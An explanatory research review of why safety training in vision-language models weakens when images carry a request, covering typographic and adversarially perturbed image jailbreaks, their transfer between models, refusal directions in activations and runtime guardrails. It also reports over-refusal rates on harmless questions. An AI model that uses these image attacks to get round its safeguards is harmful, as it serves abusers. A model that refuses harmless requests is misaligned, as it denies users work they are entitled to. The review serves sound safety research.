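# How robust safety training is in vision-language models, and what runtime guardrails add

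## What is a vision-language model, and how is it made safe?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. A user can upload a photograph and ask a question about it, and the model replies in text. The terms "multimodal large language model" and "vision large language model" mean much the same thing. People use VLMs to read documents, explain charts and operate computer screens. Like text-only chatbots, VLMs can produce hateful text or instructions for crimes, so developers train them to decline some requests, and operators can add further checks. The training works less well when part of a request is an image.

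### From pixels to an answer

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. A projector converts those vectors into the form the language model takes as input. The language model, called the backbone, processes them along with the question and produces the answer.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a particularly simple vision-language model (VLM) called LLaVA. A large share of VLM safety experiments use its successor, LLaVA-1.5, so this section uses it as the main example. One LLaVA demonstration pairs a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a vehicle with a question about what is unusual in the picture.

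The photograph goes first to the vision encoder, a network called CLIP that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. LLaVA-1.5 takes images 336 pixels square, and the encoder cuts each one into patches 14 pixels wide, 24 rows of 24. That makes 576 patches, and the encoder outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. If $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder and $W$ the projector, then

$$Z_v = g(X_v), \qquad H_v = W Z_v .$$

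In the original LLaVA, the projector $W$ is a single matrix. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced it with a small two-layer network for LLaVA-1.5. Both versions change the length of the image vectors to match the backbone's word vectors. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the lengths as 1,024 numbers before projection and 5,120 after.

The backbone splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up one vector for each. These vectors and the image vectors form a single sequence, so a ten-token question contributes ten vectors alongside the picture's 576. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, a later model family, where each patch vector enters the context "like the embedding of any other token". The image vectors need not match the vector of any actual word, so what the backbone learned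 from words is not guaranteed to apply to them.

The backbone produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and the answer so far; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. For an answer $X_a$ made up of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, and a question $X_q$, the probability of the whole is

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i}),$$

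where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A refusal comes out of exactly this process. A plain VLM has no separate switch for declining. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is a string of tokens that training has made likely after some inputs and unlikely after others.

### Language first, vision second

The backbone has usually gone through safety training on text before developers connect it to an encoder, as Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. To add vision to LLaVA, Liu and colleagues first held the encoder and backbone fixed and trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images. They then trained the projector and backbone together on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about pictures.

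Neither stage is designed to teach refusal, and the second changes the weights that hold the earlier safety training. Zong and colleagues found that this process leaves the backbone more willing to answer harmful requests, even with no image present. Developers can't easily skip the second stage. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a general account of VLMs, attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to it and little to the architecture.

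This order of assembly is becoming less common. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first phase that trains only the projector, but the developers then trained the whole model on roughly a trillion tokens of mixed text and images, and more after that. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) mixes in images from the start of base training, and its review of related work finds the same tendency in several other recent models. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3.5 was also trained natively on interleaved text, images and video. Much of the experimental work on VLM safety concerns older designs such as LLaVA-1.5, so its findings may not hold for these newer models and need to be checked on them.

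### Training a model to refuse

Safety fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights so that it declines harmful requests but still answers harmless ones. In the simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of an image, a request and a target answer, which is a refusal if the request is harmful. Training raises the probability of the target, token by token, under the formula above.

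VLGuard, the data set that Zong and colleagues built for this purpose, is small, with about 3,000 examples. It has 977 harmful images with one request each, and 1,023 harmless images with two requests each, one harmless and one harmful. Pairing the same image with both kinds of request is sensible because the model then can't tell from the image alone whether to refuse. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images wrote the requests and the answers.

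Preference training uses two answers per request, one better and one worse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, collected 100,788 such samples, each with a question, an image, a chosen response and a rejected response. The responses came from 12 different VLMs, and GPT-4V picked the winner of each pair on harmlessness and helpfulness together. One way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

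$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the image with its question, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a fixed copy made before training. The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to departures from the fixed copy. The loss falls as probability moves from the rejected answer towards the chosen one. The other common method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), first trains a separate model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the VLM so that its answers score higher.

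A "chosen" answer in SPA-VL's training data is better than the rejected one, but not necessarily safe. An automatic judge rated 11.7% of the chosen answers unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

Whatever the form of the examples, the developer has two aims that pull against each other. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write the problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r), \qquad \gamma \ge 0 .$$

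The set $D_u$ contains unsafe requests, and the loss on them, $\ell_u$, is low when the model refuses. The set $D_r$ contains retained harmless examples, and $\ell_r$ is low when the model still answers them well. The number $\gamma$ sets the weight of $\ell_r$. At $\gamma = 0$, a model that refuses everything is a perfect solution. With a very large $\gamma$, training mostly preserves the model's ordinary behaviour and does little to make it refuse unsafe requests.

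Zong and colleagues in effect tested this trade-off by varying the amount of harmless data rather than its weight in the formula. They used XSTest, a set of text questions, some of which are harmful and others of which only sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. LLaVA-1.5 originally answered 91.2% of the harmless questions. It answered 41.6% after fine-tuning on VLGuard alone, and 80.8% when they added 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's own training data. Adding these examples weakened safety only modestly: the model answered 6% of the harmful questions, compared with none after VLGuard alone and 26.5% before fine-tuning. VLGuard already contains about a thousand harmless requests, so even fine-tuning on it alone was not a pure case of $\gamma = 0$, yet the share of harmless questions answered still fell by more than half.

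### Guardrails on the same path

A runtime guardrail is a safeguard that acts while the model is in use and does not change its weights. *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts guardrails by which of three points they intervene at along the route that the ironing photograph took.

An operator can have a guard model (a separate model that judges requests or answers) check the image and question before they reach the vision-language model, and block them if it judges them unsafe. The operator can also add a warning to the prompt. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, tried a one-sentence warning that asked the model to refuse anything unsafe and explain why.

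Inside the model, a guardrail can alter the activations, the numbers each layer of the backbone passes to the next. It can also adjust the probabilities of possible next tokens as the model generates its answer, to make a harmful continuation less likely.

A guard model can read the finished answer and withhold it if it looks harmful. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) describes a system that instead responds to a harmful-looking first answer by replacing the image with a written caption and having the model answer again from text alone. The underlying language model's original safety training is more likely to work on text.

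A guard model adds a second judgement from outside the VLM, while in-process defences work through the VLM's own behaviour by changing the prompt, the activations or the choice of words. Both kinds of guardrail let the developer change the safeguard without retraining the VLM, but they usually add computation to each request. Anyone who runs a private copy of an open model can also simply leave the guardrail out, as Zhang and colleagues note, whereas the effects of fine-tuning are stored in the weights.

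### Counting refusals and failures

Suppose a tester gives a VLM 100 harmful requests. The model refuses 70 and gives harmful answers to 18. For the other 12, it writes something harmless but useless, such as a description of the picture. The tester then gives it 100 harmless requests, and it refuses 9.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer | 18% |
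| Refusal rate | Harmful requests that the model declines | 70% |
| Harmlessness rate | Answers to harmful requests that are harmless, refusals or not | 82% |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that the model declines | 9% |

The 12 useless answers are why the first two measures are separate. Liu and colleagues report both for MM-SafetyBench because a model can look safe when it has only failed to understand the question. In their tests, IDEFICS stayed safe by producing text unrelated to the request. A refusal rate should also come with a description of the requests used, since a high rate is good on harmful requests and bad on harmless ones.

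The rule for what counts as a successful attack matters just as much. Zong and colleagues mainly count an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. Under that rule, the 12 useless answers count as successes, and the attack success rate in the example rises from 18% to 30% with no change in the model. Chen and colleagues set refusals aside, then have another model judge whether each remaining answer addresses the unsafe request. When they try several wordings of one request, a single unsafe answer counts as a success, so trying more wordings can raise the rate but not lower it.

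Four test sets recur in this literature.

- VLGuard has a test portion of 1,000 images, which pairs harmful requests with harmless pictures and also includes harmful pictures.
- SPA-VL includes a harm test of 265 questions, five for each of 53 categories of harm.
- MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 pairs of text and image across 13 scenarios, with the key phrase of each question moved into the image as a picture, as lettering or as both.
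- FigStep puts a harmful instruction into the image as lettering.

A study that leaves out MM-SafetyBench's legal, financial and health advice scenarios will report a much lower average attack success rate, because an answer in those scenarios counts as safe only if it carries a disclaimer and a risk warning. With text-only prompts, the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 had an attack success rate of about 4% on hate speech and 92% on financial advice. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that older test sets rely on one-dimensional scores. Their own annotations also record how severe the harm is and how well each part of the input hides it.

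VLGuard and SPA-VL raise a different problem, because each supplies both training examples and test questions. Zong and colleagues produced VLGuard's training and test sets with the same procedure. A model fine-tuned on the training set could do well on the test set by recognising harmful requests or by picking up a spurious cue. Such a cue is a feature that goes with refusal in the training examples but has nothing to do with harm, such as a habitual opening word. If the cue also holds in the test questions, all four measures can come out the same whether the model has learned to recognise harm or only the cue.

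## Why does a model refuse in text what it answers when an image is added?

In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang and colleagues tested six models on 972 harmful requests from eight categories of MM-SafetyBench. They wrote each request once as text and once as text plus an image, then counted the refusals of each version. All six models refused less often when an image carried part of the request.

| Model | Refused as text | Refused as text plus image | Fall in points |
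|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 |

The gap also appears in GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, which are closed commercial models, so it is not just a weakness of small open ones. LLaVA-1.5 is the most extreme case, refusing six times in 972 when images were added. GPT-4o mini, which judged the responses, was told to count cautions and bare descriptions of the picture as refusals. Only the image versions can produce a bare description, so this rule probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

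The difference might have an innocent explanation, since moving part of a request into an image could make it vaguer and leave the model with less to object to. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash judge whether the text and image versions of each request had the same intent. The judges rated 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs as matching. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because, according to the published prompt, the judges saw only the text part of the image version. In MM-SafetyBench the key phrase is in the image, so the judges could not tell whether moving it there had made the request vaguer.

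The other check used GPT-5.4-mini to compare the four open models' answers, when they did not refuse, with the original text request. On average, 61% of the answers addressed the request fully, 31% addressed it in part and 7% were off topic. GPT-5.4-mini seems to have judged only a sample, since LLaVA-NeXT's figures (25.00%, 68.75% and 6.25%) are exact sixteenths, which the 933 requests it did not refuse could not produce. Still, a model that fully answers the text request after seeing only the image version has evidently understood the image version, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models misunderstood the requests.

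Liu, Shang and colleagues used a cleaner control in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They kept the wording of 1,110 malicious questions the same and paired each with a harmless photograph that the model did not need in order to answer. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 1.91% of the questions on their own, 61.53% with the photograph, and 56.87% with a blank image. Vague wording can't explain the increase, because the words are identical. The increase was smaller on prompts that people had already written to get round safeguards, where adding a photograph raised the unsafe rate from 12.73% to 21.52%.

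### Four kinds of image input

Blank and irrelevant images are the simplest case. They show that an image can weaken refusal without any harmful content of its own.

In other tests, the image carries the harmful content. For *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 images of things such as guns, knives and blood, had another model caption them, and asked VLMs to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat, a 2023 model, responded safely to 86.90% of the gun captions but only 5.72% of the gun images. It also withheld a harmful description for about 83% of the cigarette captions but only 4% of the cigarette images. Some of the categories are odd choices, since few people would want a model to refuse to describe a cigarette, but the gap still shows that the model didn't apply its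 own standard consistently to captions and images.

A request can also appear in the image as lettering, which weakens refusal more than an ordinary picture does. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran LLaVA-1.5 on the different versions of MM-SafetyBench and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. In the illegal-activity category, the attack success rate was 10.2% for text alone, 25.1% for a generated picture and 70.3% for lettering. Averaged over all 13 scenarios, the rates were 49.2%, 45.4% and 69.3%, so generated pictures did not raise the average. In the malware category, they lowered the rate from 59.6% to 18.8%. Images generally weaken refusal, but the size of the effect, and occasionally its direction, depends on what the image contains.

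In the remaining kind, an attacker computes small changes to an image's pixels to make a particular model comply. The result may look like an ordinary picture or like noise to a person. Computing these changes usually requires access to the model's weights, which raises the question of whether closed models are safe from them.

### Do pixel changes made for one model work on another?

There was good reason to expect that image attacks computed on one vision-language model would work on others. Images altered to cause errors in one image classifier often cause errors in others, and some text attacks computed on open language models have worked on commercial ones.

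Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open VLMs in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* and found almost no transfer. An altered image always worked on the model it was made for but had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same backbone. Images that worked on eight models at once still failed on other models.

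Attack images transferred only between near-copies of a model. In one test, two models started from identical weights and one had some extra training data. Images made against one model raised a score for answers that were both harmful and useful from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the other. The score reached about 87.5% on the attacked model. Images made against eight near-copies of a target worked almost fully on most targets, but not on one whose developers had split its training into two stages. Schaeffer and colleagues say they tried hard and mostly failed to find transferable images, but they do not claim that none exist.

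Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation that also helps with the wider question of why images weaken refusal. Suppose a network computes

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input and $w$ is a vector that reads off the output. A second network can compute exactly the same function with a differently oriented representation, by using $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $\tilde w = Q^{\top} w$ for some invertible matrix $Q$. Any change to the input $x$ then has the same effect on both networks.

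Adding a vector $\delta$ to the internal representation instead changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. These changes are equal only if $Q$ preserves the component of $\delta$ along $w$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the most effective vector of its length against the first network, the size of its effect on the second averages about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of its effect on the first, or 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions. The second network's output is as likely to move in the opposite direction as in the intended one.

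Gupta and colleagues suggest that for a VLM the text is the input, while an image acts more like $\delta$, because its vectors can take values that no sentence would produce. Their experiments fit this fairly well. Text strings computed on two VLMs transferred to 14 others, with success rates from 0 to 100%, and altered images did transfer between VLMs whose representations after the projector were closely aligned.

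This negative result is not reliable protection, however. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an image attack that transfers strongly across models, and attributes earlier failures to overfitting to the single model used to compute the image. At least part of the failure to transfer therefore came from the methods people had tried. Other kinds of image input do not need transfer. GPT-5.4-mini's refusals still fell by 26 points on the MM-SafetyBench images, which date from 2023, long before the model existed.

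### Finding the refusal boundary

Adding an image may shift a model's internal activations in a particular direction. Zhang and colleagues identified that direction for the four open models in their comparison.

They start with text. At each layer they take the activation of the last input token, $e(x)$, as a summary of the whole input $x$. They collect these vectors for harmless text requests and for harmful text requests that the model refused, and choose the layer at which the two groups resemble each other least. In LLaVA-1.5 this is layer 23 of 32. The safety direction is the difference between the two group averages, scaled to length one:

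$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{safe}} \rVert}.$$

The method uses text because it needs refused examples, and LLaVA-1.5's six refusals with images are too few for a stable average.

To find how far along $\hat d$ an input has to be before the model refuses, Zhang and colleagues take 20 harmless requests that the model answers normally. While the model runs, they add a multiple of $\hat d$ to the activation at the chosen layer and search for the smallest multiple that turns the answer into a refusal. The median of these multiples over the 20 requests is the refusal boundary, $\tau$. They use the same direction for text requests and requests with images, but measure the boundary separately for each because the push needed is different.

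An input's position is its distance along $\hat d$ from the average harmless input of the same kind:

$$s(x) = \bigl(e(x) - \mu_{\text{safe}}\bigr) \cdot \hat d .$$

If $s(x)$ is at least $\tau$, the input lies inside the boundary and the model should refuse.

Here is an example with invented coordinates, in which activations have two numbers instead of several thousand. Harmless text requests average $(1, 2)$ and refused harmful ones average $(7, 10)$. The difference is $(6, 8)$, which has length 10, so $\hat d = (0.6, 0.8)$. Let the boundary for text be 6. A harmful text request at $(8, 9)$ differs from the harmless average by $(7, 7)$, which gives

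$$s = 0.6 \times 7 + 0.8 \times 7 = 9.8,$$

and the model refuses. Now put part of the same request into an image. Harmless requests with images average $(5, -1)$, the boundary for images is 5, and this request lands at $(8, 0)$. It differs from the harmless average by $(3, 1)$, so $s = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$ and the model answers. The request still sits further towards refusal than a typical harmless one, just not far enough.

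### Intact but bypassed?

A direction that separates refused requests from harmless ones might accompany refusal without causing it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 50 harmless requests with images for each model and pushed the activations the same distance along $\hat d$, against it, and at right angles to it. In the invented example, these pushes would move a harmless request at $(5, -1)$ to $(8, 3)$, $(2, -5)$ or $(9, -4)$, with $s$ equal to 5, −5 or 0, and only the push along $\hat d$ would reach the boundary.

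The first three columns of figures below show the share of these harmless requests that each real model refused. The last two show the share of harmful requests that fell inside the boundary without any push.

| Model | Pushed along the direction | Pushed against it | Pushed at right angles | Harmful text inside | Harmful text plus image inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78% | 6% | 4% | 31.89% | 0.00% |
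| LLaVA-NeXT | 68% | 8% | 18% | 31.79% | 0.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 92% | 0% | 0% | 91.56% | 42.59% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 82% | 0% | 0% | 88.99% | 51.85% |

The pushing test gives causal evidence that a direction found entirely from text can still trigger refusal when an image is present, because the size of the push is constant and its direction decides the outcome. The last two columns are observational but roughly track behaviour. Of the harmful image requests, 42.59% fell inside the boundary and Qwen2.5-VL refused 49.79%. Of the harmful text requests, 91.56% fell inside and it refused 82.00%.

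Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the safety mechanism is intact and that image requests bypass it by falling on the wrong side of the boundary. The pushing test supports only part of this conclusion, because the pushed inputs were harmless.

If pushing a model's activations along the refusal direction makes it refuse a harmless request, its refusal response clearly works. But this test does not show that the model can still tell harmful image requests from harmless ones. The direction mixes recognizing harm with refusing, because it contrasts harmful requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered, and these differ both in harm and in the model's reaction.

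The paper's term for the boundary, "text-derived", is only partly accurate. The direction comes from text, but Zhang and colleagues had to recalibrate the boundary on inputs with images. Their remedy trains the model to move harmful image requests across the recalibrated boundary.

### A shift or a blur

A harmful image request can fall short of the boundary in two ways. It can move closer to the harmless requests, as in the invented example, where its distance from them fell from 9.8 to 2.6. The model has then lost part of the distinction between harmful and harmless. Alternatively, all requests with images might shift away from the boundary together and keep their distances from one another. The harmful request would still be at 9.8, but the push needed to reach the boundary might have grown to 12. In that case the model would still separate harmful from harmless, and a constant correction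 would restore refusal.

Liu, Shang and colleagues describe a slide. They write the activation for a question $x$ with an image as

$$h(x, \text{img}) = h^*(x, \text{img}) + \alpha\,\bigl[h(x, \text{img}') - h(x)\bigr],$$

where $h^*$ is an ideal activation that contains the visual information without the side effect, $\text{img}'$ is a meaningless image, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strong the side effect is. The bracket is the change that a meaningless image makes on its own. As evidence they plot the activations of three models, and inputs with images form a separate cluster from text, even when the image is blank or full of noise. The plots prove little about safety by themselves, because any model that uses images has to represent them somehow. The formula gets most of its support from the jump in unsafe answers with a blank image.

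Zou and colleagues tested whether replacing a caption with an image shifts the model's activations towards "safe". They computed the average change in activation across harmful requests and took its cosine similarity with the direction from harmful to harmless text, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The similarity was above 0.7 for the requests that got past the model's safeguards and below 0.2 for those that did not. Blank images also gave a positive value. This is a correlation, and a rather unsurprising one, since the last token's activation may already reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

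In their other, more informative experiment, Zou and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the activations of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Classifiers trained and tested on text reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. When applied to requests with images, the text classifiers' accuracy fell to about 60%, and they labelled roughly 70% of the harmful requests as safe. New classifiers trained on requests with images reached only about 65%. A uniform shift in the activations would explain the text classifiers' drop, but it would also have let the new classifiers recover the lost accuracy.

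In these two models, harmful and harmless image requests seem to overlap, which a shift alone cannot explain. However, the 65% figure has limitations. The model that wrote the captions was given the request, so a caption may state a hazard that the picture only implies, making the text task easier. A linear classifier can also miss information that the model encodes in another form. And both models date from 2023. Qwen2.5-VL still places 43% of harmful image requests inside its boundary, so the overlap may be smaller in newer models, but none of these studies ran the same classifier test on it.

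### Did adding vision damage the safety training itself?

Another explanation is that retraining the backbone for vision overwrites some of its safety training, as Zong and colleagues' results with LLaVA suggested.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, used LLaVA's training data to turn LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a language model with extensive safety training, into a VLM. They first removed every example that an automatic check flagged as unsafe in text or image. The model's attack success rate still rose from 10.4% to 54.4% on text-only tests, and it was 96.2% on tests with images. Harmful training examples were therefore not the main cause of the loss of safety. The model also refused fewer harmless questions in XSTest, declining 19.6% of them, down from 68%.

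Lee and colleagues then compared the activations of the original and retrained models on the same harmful questions. Cosine similarity fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had identified as especially important for recognising malicious requests. It fell further, to about 0.2, in deeper layers, so the size of the change alone does not distinguish the safety layers from the others.

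Xu and colleagues found that adding vision did almost no damage to text safety. On captions of gun images, the language model Mistral-7B responded safely 52.46% of the time, and the VLM built from it did so 51.94% of the time. The pattern was similar across three model pairs and seven categories. Lee and colleagues found a larger effect, and differences between the tests may explain some of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues asked for descriptions of harmful captions. Much of the increase Lee and colleagues found comes from WildJailbreak, a set of adversarially worded requests, where attack success rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. On the plainer requests of SorryBench, it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. Safety training may survive well enough for plain requests but fail sooner against adversarial ones. This is a guess, because the studies also used different models and judges.

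Google's Gemma models allow a rough comparison across generations, because Gemma 2 takes only text while Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 also take images. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, searched automatically for text prompts that draw harmful answers from each model. The attack success rate was 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. A simpler test without the search gave the same ranking, with rates of 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%.

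Mitra hypothesizes that the architectural changes for vision may have disrupted Gemma 3's text safety. Changes in the training data or safety training could equally be responsible, and the models also differ in size, at 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters. Every Gemma 3 search run scored worse than every run of the other two models, but with only three runs per model, such a comparison cannot reach conventional statistical significance. Since the prompts contained no images, the comparison tests only for damage to text safety. If vision caused the damage in Gemma 3, Gemma 4's better scores show that a developer can avoid or repair it.

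### A gap that begins in pretraining

Adding a blank image to the question raises LLaVA-1.5's unsafe rate from 1.91% to 56.87%. The weights are the same in both cases, so damage to them cannot explain the increase. Part of the cause must be how image vectors enter the backbone.

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, trace the problem to the training stage that updates only the projector. This stage rewards any image vectors that lead to a correct caption, even if they don't resemble word vectors. In LLaVA, the average distance between an image vector and a word vector was more than 30 times that between two word vectors.

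Yang and colleagues measured how far image vectors differ from word vectors in average and spread, summed over all layers. Models with a larger gap tended to give more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71 for the gap in the finished model and 0.78 for the gap after the projector stage. The two gaps correlated at 0.93, which suggests that later training leaves the early mismatch largely in place. However, the comparison covers only a handful of models, some of them variants of LLaVA-1.5, and a correlation of 0.71 could easily arise by chance with so few points.

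To look for the mismatch deeper inside the model, Xu and colleagues converted each layer's activation into word probabilities and found the layers where the probability of apologetic words such as "sorry" rose most. The model's attention to harmful words in a text request also peaked in these layers, and blocking that attention here reduced refusals more than blocking it in other layers. Images and captions with the same meaning had quite different activations in these layers. Xu and colleagues conclude that the safety mechanism for text does not transfer to images because the layers responsible for refusal do not receive image content in a form they respond to.

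"Never" is accurate for the models they tested, which responded safely to at most 6% of harmful images. It is too strong for Qwen2.5-VL or GPT-5.4-mini, which still refuse about half of harmful image requests. If the claim is taken as a matter of degree, it is close to Zhang and colleagues' view that a refusal mechanism exists but image content often fails to trigger it.

### What happens when researchers intervene

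Experiments that change one factor at a time can show which of these factors contribute. Yang and colleagues added a penalty at the projector stage to pull image vectors towards word vectors. The unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5 fell by up to 16.3%, depending on the test, even though they used no safety data. This is the best evidence that the early mismatch causes some of the unsafe behaviour. Many unsafe answers remained, which suggests that the mismatch is not the only cause.

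Lee and colleagues froze layers 6 to 14 while adding vision to the model. Attack success, averaged over the text and image tests, fell from 75.3% to 66.4%, with most of the improvement on text. Freezing other layers helped less. Changes in layers 6 to 14 therefore cause some loss of text safety, but freezing them does little to make the model safer on requests with images.

Xu and colleagues averaged a caption's activations and added the result to the activations of the matching image. Refusals rose, most of all when they did this in the layers they had linked to apologies. The refusal mechanism evidently can act while an image is present, which agrees with the pushing test. It is less clear that better alignment caused the increase, because the added activations also carry the caption's content, and the model was already better at refusing captions. Methods that correct activations at runtime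 also restore many refusals, but their results are similarly ambiguous, because pushing a model towards refusal can work without improving its recognition of harm.

Most of these accounts are compatible because they concern different stages of a model's training and use. The projector stage leaves image vectors far from word vectors, later training alters the backbone, and each new image then shifts the activations away from the region where the model learned to refuse. But Lee and colleagues disagree with Xu and colleagues about how much text safety survives, and the 65% classifier result is hard to reconcile with the claim that recognition of harm is fully intact.

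Llama 3.2 Vision makes it hard to explain these failures with a single cause. Its refusal rate drops by 27 points when an image carries part of the request, but it processes images differently from LLaVA. LLaVA uses a projector to put image information in the same input sequence as the word vectors, while Llama 3.2 Vision feeds it into the backbone through separate cross-attention layers. The distance between image and word vectors in a shared sequence is therefore not an obvious cause of Llama 3.2 Vision's failures.

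## Does safety fine-tuning teach harm or surface wording?

Before safety fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gives unsafe answers to 64.25% of the harmful questions that Chen and colleagues took from VLGuard's test set. After fine-tuning on VLGuard mixed with ordinary LLaVA data, it gives unsafe answers to 0.23%. The model may have learned to recognise harm, or it may rely on a spurious cue that the training and test questions share. Chen and colleagues found such a cue in the first word of the question, and they call safety that depends on it a "safety mirage".

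### Lopsided questions

Chen and colleagues counted the first words of VLGuard's training questions. More than 80% of the harmless questions, which the model is trained to answer, start with "what". The harmful questions, which it is trained to refuse, often start with "can" or "share", and "share" occurs only in harmful questions. This pattern was probably unintentional, since GPT-4 wrote the questions and language models tend to reuse a few phrasings when they write thousands of questions of one kind.

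A user can usually replace "share" with another word and still be asking for the same thing, but a word like "crime" carries part of the request's meaning. Chen and colleagues compare models that learn surface wording to image classifiers that learn the background of a photograph instead of the object in it.

VLGuard pairs each harmless image with both harmful and harmless requests, so the model has to rely on the text to tell them apart. This may have encouraged the shortcut, because the opening word is the easiest part of the text to use. Chen and colleagues counted only opening words, so the data may contain other cues of the same kind.

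### From an imbalance to a rule

Supervised fine-tuning strengthens whichever features predict the target response, and it strengthens the best predictors fastest. The loss does not identify which part of the question made a refusal appropriate.

A toy model shows how this works. Suppose the decision to refuse depends on two signals. The signal $c$ is +1 if the question has an opening typical of harmful questions, such as "share", and −1 if it opens with "what". The signal $h$ is +1 if the model's reading of the content suggests harm and −1 if it doesn't. The probability of refusal is

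$$p = \sigma(w_c\, c + w_h\, h),$$

where $w_c$ and $w_h$ are the weights on the two signals and $\sigma$ again maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 when the target is a refusal and 0 when it is an answer, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_c = \eta\,(y-p)\,c, \qquad \Delta w_h = \eta\,(y-p)\,h .$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the training questions are harmful, the opening word agrees with the target 90% of the time, and the model's harm signal agrees with it 70% of the time. Both weights start at zero, so $p$ is 0.5 for every question. On average, the first step adds $0.4\eta$ to the weight on the word and $0.2\eta$ to the weight on harm. As the word starts to predict most targets correctly, the errors $y - p$ shrink, leaving less error for the harm signal to correct.

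If the two signals' errors are independent, training converges to $w_c = \ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ and $w_h = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The table shows the result for questions whose harm the model identifies correctly.

| Question | Score | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, opens with "share" | 2.20 + 0.85 = 3.05 | 95% |
| Harmful, opens with "what" | −2.20 + 0.85 = −1.35 | 21% |
| Harmless, opens with "what" | −2.20 − 0.85 = −3.05 | 5% |
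| Harmless, opens with "share" | 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35 | 79% |

The large weight on the opening word makes the model answer harmful questions that open with "what" and refuse harmless ones that open with "share". Adding a constant to every score, to make the model more cautious or more permissive overall, would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. The problem would not show up in the training data either, because these weights are the best possible ones for predicting the targets from these two signals. A real model has far more signals and can get better at recognizing harm as it trains, so the example shows only the direction of the effect, not its size.

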